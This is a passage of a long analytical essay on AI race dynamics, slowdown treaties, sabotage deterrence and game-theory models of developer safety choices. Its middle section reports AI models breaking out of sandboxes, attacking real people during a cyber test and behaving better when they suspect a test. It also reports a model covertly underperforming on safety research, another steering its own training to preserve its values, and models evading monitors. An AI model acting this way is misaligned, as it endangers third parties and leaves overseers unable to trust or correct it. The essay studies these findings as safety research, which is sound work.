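In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo explains that this openness would speed up safety research, reveal whether a company had given its AI hidden loyalties, and let other companies and countries catch up. With several equally capable developers, no small group could use AI to take over. A reader of the project's announcement doubted that private companies would survive that long. The reader argued that a government that believed in superintelligence strongly enough to make the deal would probably take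 over the companies, which would bring back the concentration of power the plan is meant to prevent.

Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would later add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. They expect that a secret project using smuggled chips would be too small to keep up with the open ones.

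A slowdown creates its own danger because the world keeps making chips. If the deal collapsed after several years, a new race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the one the deal stopped, and go much faster. The plan proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which the data centres built since the agreement are destroyed if it breaks down. Each country might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. The countries could also build them abroad, where a rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. In Kokotajlo's example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada.

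Even with the slowdown, change would be very fast by ordinary standards. The economy would grow by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would have jobs. Development would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI outperformed the top human experts, and could stay paused until alignment was solved.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains at length how the United States and China would watch and threaten each other but gives no procedure for making decisions. This gap is serious because inspectors from the two countries could see the same training run and disagree about whether it was safe, and destroying each other's data centres is a very blunt way to settle a disagreement. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing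 Russian roulette with everyone.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. This is his best answer to officials who say China wouldn't stop, because an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers even without China's agreement, though only while China is behind.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to prevent a race without a treaty. Any country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first with secret cyberattacks and as a last resort by striking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. They think the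 great powers are already in this position because AI projects are so easy to sabotage. If they are right, no country can get far ahead unless its rivals tolerate it.

The proposal accepts the first half of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, that rivals would attack, and tries to use that threat as a deterrent. This works only if an attack would succeed. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a major project, and bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start the war everyone wants to avoid. Nuclear deterrence also relies on each side noticing a launch, but a country might not notice that its rival's AI had begun to improve itself, or might attack a harmless training run by mistake.

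In the same essay collection, Karl Mueller adds that secret sabotage is hard to trace, which weakens any threat to retaliate for it. A country that fears sabotage can also hide and harden its facilities, making its progress harder for rivals to judge. Miles Brundage, also in the collection, distinguishes between attacking a rival because it seems to be winning and enforcing safety standards that it has clearly broken. With agreed standards, a country knows what will provoke an attack and can avoid it. Sabotage is therefore more promising for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one, and Plan A uses its threat of destruction roughly as a means of enforcement.

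### What waiting costs

Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, and that an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Plans to slow down tend to treat the present as safe despite these deaths. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

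Bostrom's simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live for about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

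These limits apply to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. When waiting makes it safer, the best delay in Bostrom's model is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after, 1/40 and 1/1,400. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19%.

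Nine years is close to the delay in Plan A. Kokotajlo thinks a race would more likely than not end in loss of control, and at that level of risk Bostrom's simplest model roughly supports Plan A's timetable. In more elaborate versions, safety improves fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. The best policy, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years.

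Bostrom objects to the premise that holding back does little harm, and his objection succeeds against a ban with no end date. It doesn't support a race, because countries that are racing can't easily pause at the end. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were level at that point, both could suspend large training runs while inspectors confirmed that their biggest data centres were idle. The models also include only people alive today. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile for somebody who gives weight to future generations.

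Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous countries, an agency enforcing the pause might become oppressive, and a temporary halt might become permanent. Plan A's openness helps with the risk of work moving elsewhere, but its pause has no fixed end, so it could still become permanent. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

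### Whether speed could be steadying

Sarah Kreps, in her essay for the Perry World House and RAND collection, argues that a faster race wouldn't necessarily make war more likely. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, while each was deeply uncertain about the other. A shorter period of uncertainty would leave less time for such crises. AGI might then help prevent wars by showing leaders how a rival would probably interpret a blockade or sanctions.

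Kreps assumes that governments and companies can follow one another's progress through published test results and the computing power in use. She admits that a country might gain by keeping secrets while others were open. A race gives every country more reason for secrecy, so it is likely to destroy the conditions that would make speed safe. Her argument does show that slow development in secret could be dangerous too. It is a good argument for the openness in Plan A but a weaker one for hurrying.

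### If nuclear deterrence survives

James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that even superintelligence could free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Both the race and *The Manhattan Trap* depend on the belief that it could. To disarm a rival, the country would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment, using thousands of machines in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The rival could add decoys or move its submarines into a large lake, beyond the reach of ships that hunt them. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough, because the rival could smuggle small bombs into the country's cities.

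North Korea shows that other advantages count for little against such weapons. It has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, a country that comes second can still protect its vital interests, so it has less reason to race or to attack the leader.

Fearon also considers the possibility that he is wrong and AI could do almost anything. He argues that racing for such powers still wouldn't make much sense, because nobody could be sure of holding even their own government to account. Katzke and Futerman give a similar warning about power at home.

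Fearon's argument weakens the claims about war much more than the rest of the case against racing. A nuclear arsenal doesn't protect citizens from a coup in their own capital or stop an AI from escaping its developers. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own. A sound deterrent also doesn't help if leaders lose faith in it. Mueller points out that a country might attack because it wrongly believed its rival would soon be able to disarm it. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but he agrees that mutual fear could be dangerous in a crisis.

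Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups who could use AI to make biological weapons or spread distrust. The United States and China share an interest in preventing this, which gives them another reason to cooperate. The same threat complicates Plan A, because publishing how to build the best models helps honest competitors catch up but could also help terrorists. Kokotajlo considers most misuse by weak actors manageable but makes an exception for biological weapons.

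Fearon's argument also allows that an AI advantage could be valuable without being decisive. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and neither side's nuclear weapons would necessarily prevent that. A government could want to stay ahead for this reason without believing that superintelligence would let anyone rule the world. Katzke and Futerman don't object to a general lead in technology, and think a country can keep one without racing to superintelligence. That depends on being able to tell the two efforts apart, and at present the same companies, chips and training runs serve both.

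## Does each gain in power add danger?

Yudkowsky assumed without argument that a slightly more powerful AI is slightly more dangerous, and most other people in the debate plan as if he were right. Developers who plan to use up their lead would stop before their models became too capable, and Plan A would halt training while people kept using existing models. If a more powerful system could also be safer, developers would have less reason to keep the first AGI as weak as its task allows, and the first-mover problem would be easier to escape.

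### Ability and inclination

The danger from an AI system depends on how much harm it could do if it acted against its developers' wishes (its ability) and how likely it is to act that way (its inclination). As a rough rule,

Danger = ability × inclination

Suppose a company's AI agent could do $1 million of damage and misbehaves in one job out of 1,000, so the expected damage is $1,000 per job. Its successor could do $5 million of damage but misbehaves in only one job out of 10,000. The expected damage falls to $500 per job, so the more powerful agent is half as dangerous. If the successor misbehaved in one job out of 4,000 instead, the expected damage would be $1,250 per job, and the gain in power would have added danger.

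This arithmetic suits harm that a company can pay for and recover from. Killing everyone is different, because a system adds directly to that risk only if it is able to do it. Once it is able, the risk is above zero however well it behaves. Heavy use also makes a small inclination to misbehave matter more. If jobs are independent, an agent that misbehaves in one job out of 10,000 has a 63% chance of misbehaving at least once in 10,000 jobs. So at the first critical try, Yudkowsky's premise is true almost by definition. Whether it holds for gains before and after that point depends on how that inclination changes.

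Economists who model AI races have assumed different answers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a more capable model is more dangerous because it is both more likely to pursue goals its developers didn't intend and better able to escape control. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, assume that danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of a safety threshold. The threshold represents something like the state of alignment research, and it rises at a steady rate. As long as capability stays below it, extra power adds no danger. Because both models assume their answers, neither can show whether Yudkowsky is right.

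### Why a pause leaves some of the danger in place

Gan separates the danger into two kinds. State risk comes from using a system of a given power, and it builds up over time. If a company runs the same model for another year, a fault that its testers missed could cause a catastrophe at any point in that year. Step risk comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It builds up with each gain in ability, whether the gain takes a week or a year.

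In Gan's model, the hazard, meaning the chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened yet, is

λ = (h + k × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

F is capability, from 0 for an AI that automates machine learning engineering to 1 for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The state hazard at that capability is h, and the step hazard per unit of capability gained is k. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both hazards. During a pause, capability stops rising, so dF/dt is zero and the step term disappears. The state term remains because the existing model is still there, but it shrinks as researchers learn more.

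Suppose a model's state hazard is 2% a month and training its successor adds another 4%. A pause immediately cuts the total from 6% to 2%. With Gan's figure for the pace of safety research, a year's work multiplies the hazard by about 0.36, so a year-long pause ends with a hazard of 0.7% a month. The chance of a catastrophe during that year is still about 14%. But the same research also cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. The pause therefore reduces the overall risk if later development would otherwise carry more than about a 21% chance of catastrophe. This threshold is the same for a pause of any length, because the risk added during the pause and the risk avoided later grow in proportion. If the state hazard were 5% a month, the threshold would be about 44%. Pausing with a very dangerous system already running is therefore much harder to justify than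 pausing before anybody has built it.

A developer's computing power also grows while it waits, so it can move faster afterwards and spend less time at each later level. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates this effect for one scenario. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard, because the first model isn't very dangerous, and removes 0.201 later. Overall, this raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 19% in relative terms. Later pauses help less, and a pause that begins after month 12.8 lowers that chance.

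This seems to contradict the AI Futures Project's advice to save most of the delay for late in the takeoff. But step risk cancels out of the comparison only because the scenario assumes that researchers learn nothing during the pause that makes the later steps safer. The project favors a late pause mainly because of what researchers, and by then their AIs, could learn during it. The scenario also assumes that step risk is proportional to speed. If a rushed advance is disproportionately dangerous, catching up quickly after an early pause could add more risk than the pause removed.

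In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which includes only state risk, a developer that is above the safety threshold has to pause until the threshold catches up. If it is six months of full-speed work above the threshold, and safety advances at half that speed, the pause has to last a year, with some risk of disaster throughout. A developer that kept exactly level with the threshold would never need to pause.

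### What the strongest systems can do

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulation by the UK's AISI of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI went on to make harder simulations, and the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. Unlike earlier networks, it had no weak path for models to find, and its security followed many of the practices that experts recommend. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

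*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this was 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median run took 42.6 hours and $429 of computing for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected the network to hold for much longer. They had also never seen models in these tests form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools.

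The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't get the same results. But the first-mover problem concerns a system that may act on its own or be stolen, and safeguards built to refuse customers' requests might not stop it in either case. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation of the test, since a real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours.

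A second set of tests shows a large but less complete improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. Ability is clearly rising quickly, at least in hacking, but no result of this kind shows anything close to the ability to kill everyone.

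AISI told the models to break in, so its results measure their ability to do it. The results are almost no evidence of whether the models would break in without being told to, since a perfectly obedient model and a treacherous one could both get full marks.

### How often they misbehave

The most useful tests of inclination give a model an ordinary job and an opportunity to break the rules. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes one that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release. The model gets a routine task inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. The testers deliberately weaken the sandbox and leave something outside it that would help with the task. Recent models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but once there, they behave in misaligned ways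 far less often than earlier models did.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. By the simple rule above, each lapse by the newer model would have to do more than twelve times as much harm for the danger to have grown. The comparison with Opus 5.5 is less encouraging. That model already used them in only 3.3% of scenarios, so inclination barely changed between the two, but ability rose. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5.

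Measuring progress from Mythos 5 makes the improvement look larger, because that model behaved unusually badly. During AISI's hacking tests in July, it took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it tried to attack people outside the exercise through the software they relied on. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model they tested. A fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore be partly a return to normal after one bad model.

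A more serious reason to doubt the low figure is that a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases when AISI ran its own alignment tests.

The 96% comes from a different test, but suppose the same share applied to the sandbox scenarios, so that the model had no suspicion in 4% of them. If all of its misbehaviour happened in those cases, it misbehaved in 3.1 out of every 4, or about 78%. If suspicion made no difference, its rate at work would be the same 3.1% as in the test. The published figure is consistent with both rates and with anything in between. The 78% is an extreme case, and considering that something might be a test is weaker than believing it. Even so, a low score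 from a model that nearly always suspects a test is little evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reviews results from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Investigators looked for signs of this awareness with tools that read a model's internal states, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema found almost nothing in the report about which way the choices changed, or by how much.

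Thinking that nothing is real can also make a model behave worse, so the direction of the effect isn't obvious. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the July incident for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers saw similar results in other companies' models. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that so easily accepts invalid reasons in a test could do the same outside one.

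Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better in this kind of test because of better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Outside reviewers haven't been in a position to settle the question. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies partly on the company's experience with earlier models. It lists as limitations that awareness of evaluation may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they had only the report itself to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it redacted nothing. In November the company rated the risk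 from Mythos 5.2 as low. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

An AI's inclination to misbehave matters less if somebody catches the misbehaviour before it does harm. Companies commonly have a second AI read an agent's actions and reasoning and block anything suspicious. AISI has tracked the properties that make this possible. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they expected. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra performs better than its predecessors and is also better at avoiding monitoring. In the earlier example, the successor was half as dangerous per job. But if monitors caught 90% of the old agent's misbehaviour and only 60% of the new one's, the expected damage would double,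 from $100 per job to $200.

### Whether stronger systems make themselves safer

Some people believe almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's premise. They argue that a stronger system better understands what people mean and can help solve alignment, so weak and clumsy systems may be more dangerous.

Some evidence supports the point about understanding. Older stories about AI, such as Williamson's, often feature a machine that takes its instructions too literally, and today's models rarely seem to have that trouble. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried several simple remedies for sandbox escapes. They described the sandbox and its rules to the model, gave it a way to report weaknesses, and had a separate check review its actions before they ran. The remedies reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%, which would lower a rate of one case in four to one in a hundred. Part of this reduction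 must come from the model understanding the rules and following them, though the separate check would work on a model that did neither.

But understanding isn't enough if the model doesn't act on it. Mythos 5 could correctly say that an attack would hurt real people, but it often attacked anyway. A more capable version might only get better at answering such questions, or it might use its understanding to deceive its developers, as *AGI Ruin* warns.

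The second half of the claim is that strong AIs speed up safety research, and they do speed up research in general. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR that AI makes research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as three times. In one exercise, biologists and other experts had 16 hours to work on a difficult problem with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent figure for work teams had produced with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Mythos 5.2 still showed poor judgement, overrating how new its ideas were and citing papers that were only loosely relevant. This is a worse fault in alignment research than in writing code, because a wrong theory of alignment may not fail as visibly as a broken program usually does.

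Faster research helps only if enough of the speed-up goes to safety. The table uses Gan's formula to show how much this matters. It starts from the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe, half of it from state risk and half from step risk, and applies a 1.9-fold speed-up to different kinds of research.

| What becomes 1.9 times as fast | Chance of catastrophe |
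|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Capability gains and safety research | 65% |
| Capability gains only | 87% |
| Safety research only | 35% |

When capability and safety research both speed up, the world spends less time at each level of capability, so state risk falls by almost half. Step risk stays the same because researchers know as much about safety at each level as they would have anyway. In this model, AI that helped both kinds of research equally would therefore reduce the danger modestly, while AI that helped only with capability would increase it sharply. Gan assumed the even split between state and step risk, so the order of the outcomes is more reliable than their size.

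It is uncertain whether AI helps safety and capability research equally, and OpenAI's rather worrying 2026 finding was that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) discusses this alongside similar behaviour in other models, including attempts by Fable 5.2 to steer its own training to preserve its values. It calls these "sparks of scheming" and argues that the models' stated reasons tend to be well-meaning, if misguided. Good intentions would make a takeover less likely, but they don't make the research more useful. If a developer's AIs hold back on safety research and work normally on capability research, the situation moves towards the 87% in the table.

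Stronger models also help people defend themselves. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find flaws in its Firefox browser. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, reported that each round left fewer and subtler bugs, although Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's rate of discovery. An attacker with the same model would now find fewer flaws to exploit. This is good evidence that a more capable model can make the world safer while its developer controls it, but the evidence doesn't apply to a model that has its own reasons to keep a flaw secret.

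### The measurement that matters most

The evidence supports a narrower premise than Yudkowsky's. Each gain in ability has raised the harm a misbehaving system could do. But the most capable Claude models don't appear more inclined to misbehave than the ones before them, and in tests they are much less inclined to than Mythos 5 was. So danger rises with power when ability grows faster than developers' means of keeping a system well-behaved and monitoring it, which is close to what Fudenberg and Koh assume. The minimality principle still makes sense for any ability that could do permanent harm, because the first system with that ability brings a new risk. It is weaker as a rule for every small gain, because refusing a stronger model could mean keeping a worse-behaved one.

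The biggest unknown is how much the good behaviour depends on the model suspecting a test. A developer could give each new model the same realistic tasks in two conditions and compare how often it misbehaves. In one, the model suspects a test; in the other, researchers have removed the signs of a test or suppressed the suspicion inside the model. If Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in about 3% of cases in both conditions, and its successors did no worse as they grew more capable, Yudkowsky's premise would look wrong for systems of this kind. The premise would look right if the rate without suspicion were 30% and rose with each generation, and the improvement since Mythos 5 would then be mostly an illusion. Outside testers would have to run the comparison or check it, because the developer has a product to sell. They should also repeat it on safety research tasks, where the harm from a model holding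 back is hard to notice.

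## Does a race make the first developer less careful?

A developer that plans to use its lead to work on safety has to stay careful while a rival catches up. Economists and AI researchers have studied this situation with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their models, every developer wants to avoid a catastrophe, but precautions take time, so a more careful developer may lose the race to a less careful one.

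### The lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

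A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. The follower's expected payoffs are then:

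Overtake: s − Δ

Let the leader win: (1 − e) × s

Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which is the same as s being greater than Δ/e. A leader that chose more safety than this would lose the race, and one that chose less would run a risk for nothing. Safety can't go above 1, so

Leader's safety = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, it gives these results:

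| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff, whether it overtakes or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

The same lead can therefore go with near-certain disaster or complete safety, depending on how much the teams mind losing to each other.

The model expresses a lead as a fraction of the delay that complete safety would cause, so if that delay is ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months. Kokotajlo expects the real safety work to take more than a year. If it took exactly a year, a six-month lead would count as 0.5, and the leader would run a 50% risk at an enmity of 1 and no risk at an enmity of 0.5. Making precautions quicker helps in the same way as a longer lead, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards kinds of AI where a developer gains little by skimping on precautions.

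A more conscientious leader can't improve on this result by itself. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the formula gives a safety of 0.4. If the leader insisted on 0.5, the follower could win with a safety of just under 0.3, leaving the world with a more dangerous AI than if the leader had accepted 0.4. This is a serious problem for the idea that a careful developer should build the first system, because the size of its lead limits how careful it can be and still win.

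More teams usually make disaster more likely, because the gap in capability between the best two tends to shrink. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every team knows the others' capabilities and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The model ends when one team wins, so it leaves out the part of the first-mover problem in which a successful first team still has to fear the others.

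### What rivals know about each other

It seems natural that teams would take fewer risks if they knew where they stood, since a team far ahead would have no reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge can instead increase the danger. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

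| What each team knows | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's can't tell whether cutting precautions would change the result, so it has less reason to cut them. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take big risks if they are evenly matched. This makes public knowledge the most dangerous condition in the first column.

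In the second column, lower enmity means that the leader needs a smaller gap before it chooses complete safety, and public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know, which is a stronger claim than their results support. In their model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge. Real developers could hardly choose ignorance, though Armstrong and colleagues think companies are now close to it, since they know what resources they have but not how hard AGI is to build.

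The higher score always wins in that model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. Their model has two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and a number m for how decisive the race is. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

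1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 99.8% when m is 30. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the earlier model. The leader's safety is again the lead divided by enmity, and the follower's is (1 − e) times the leader's, which agrees with the calculation above.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in precautions has more effect on who wins. They also found that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is very decisive. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9, this happens when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of learning that a rival is far behind outweighs the danger of learning that it is close.

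The paper uses the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew how much extra effort would help, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and they spent heavily to get it. Edward Teller and some of his colleagues had calculated that the first test was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere but still worried that it might, and the Americans went ahead with it. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

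Two Cold War cases suggest that accurate information about a rival can either calm a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four, compared with its own 40. Knowing this earlier would probably have calmed the race. But when the Americans learned from Sputnik, the first satellite, that they were slightly behind in space, they hurried. They revived a delayed satellite project, failed in a test in December 1957 and reached orbit in January 1958.

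These examples fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to illustrate it, and most of them show states moving faster without showing that they took fewer precautions. The model also treats decisiveness as one fixed number, which is hard to guess for AI. They expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one. Today's frontier models fit that description, and public benchmarks show everyone which developers are close. Information does the most harm under this combination of conditions. If AGI depends on a discovery nobody can foresee, the race is less decisive and openness about capabilities should help.

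This complicates the proposal that the government measure how far apart the labs are, because labs that learned they were close might cut their precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's precautions matter too. A follower may run dangerous tests before the race ends, as AI companies do with each new model. If the winner's and the loser's precautions count equally, both sides become less careful. At an enmity of 1, states that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's precautions mattered, provided that amount was below the maximum. A state's precautions still slow it down just as much, but they now do less to prevent a disaster.

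### When too many firms are racing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe. When more firms share the same pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and conditional risk, the paper's term for the chance of catastrophe once somebody has reached AGI, also rises.

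They also find that each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level, and to lose if it is above. All of the firms race even when they expect to lose. Dziuda explained in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

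A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Each firm spends some share of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. If it reaches AGI first, the chance of catastrophe equals the share it spent on speed. A firm that wins safely gains 1, the others gain nothing, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. A firm that spent everything on speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI, and firms discount the future by 5% a year. When each firm makes its best choice given what the others are doing, the results are:

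| Number of firms | Chance of catastrophe | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Chance of catastrophe if every firm has ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | +0.15 | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | −0.13 | 28% |

With five firms, each expects to lose 0.13 when AGI arrives. If one dropped out while the other four carried on as before, it would give up its chance of the prize and still face their 27% risk of catastrophe. Its expected loss would roughly double, to 0.27.

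The last column shows why extra resources can either raise or lower risk. With two firms, each expects to gain at the end of the race. More resources bring that gain closer, which makes the firm's position more valuable. The firm then has more to lose by finishing with an unsafe AGI, so it spends a larger share on safety. With five firms, each expects a loss, and more resources bring it closer. This worsens the firm's position, so it has less to lose by gambling on a quick win and spends a larger share on speed. With three firms, the position is worth nothing whatever their resources, and the risk stays at 25%.

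The changes in this example are small, but their direction matches the result in the full model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but raises conditional risk only when the number of firms is above the critical number, and lowers it when the number is below. A limit on computing power would therefore delay AGI in any industry, while making it safer in a crowded one and more dangerous in a small one. The critical number in the example is three. If each firm's loss from a catastrophe were twice the value of the prize, the critical number would be two and a half, and an industry of three firms would be above it. Nobody has measured these values for real AI companies, so it isn't clear whether the industry is above or below its critical number.

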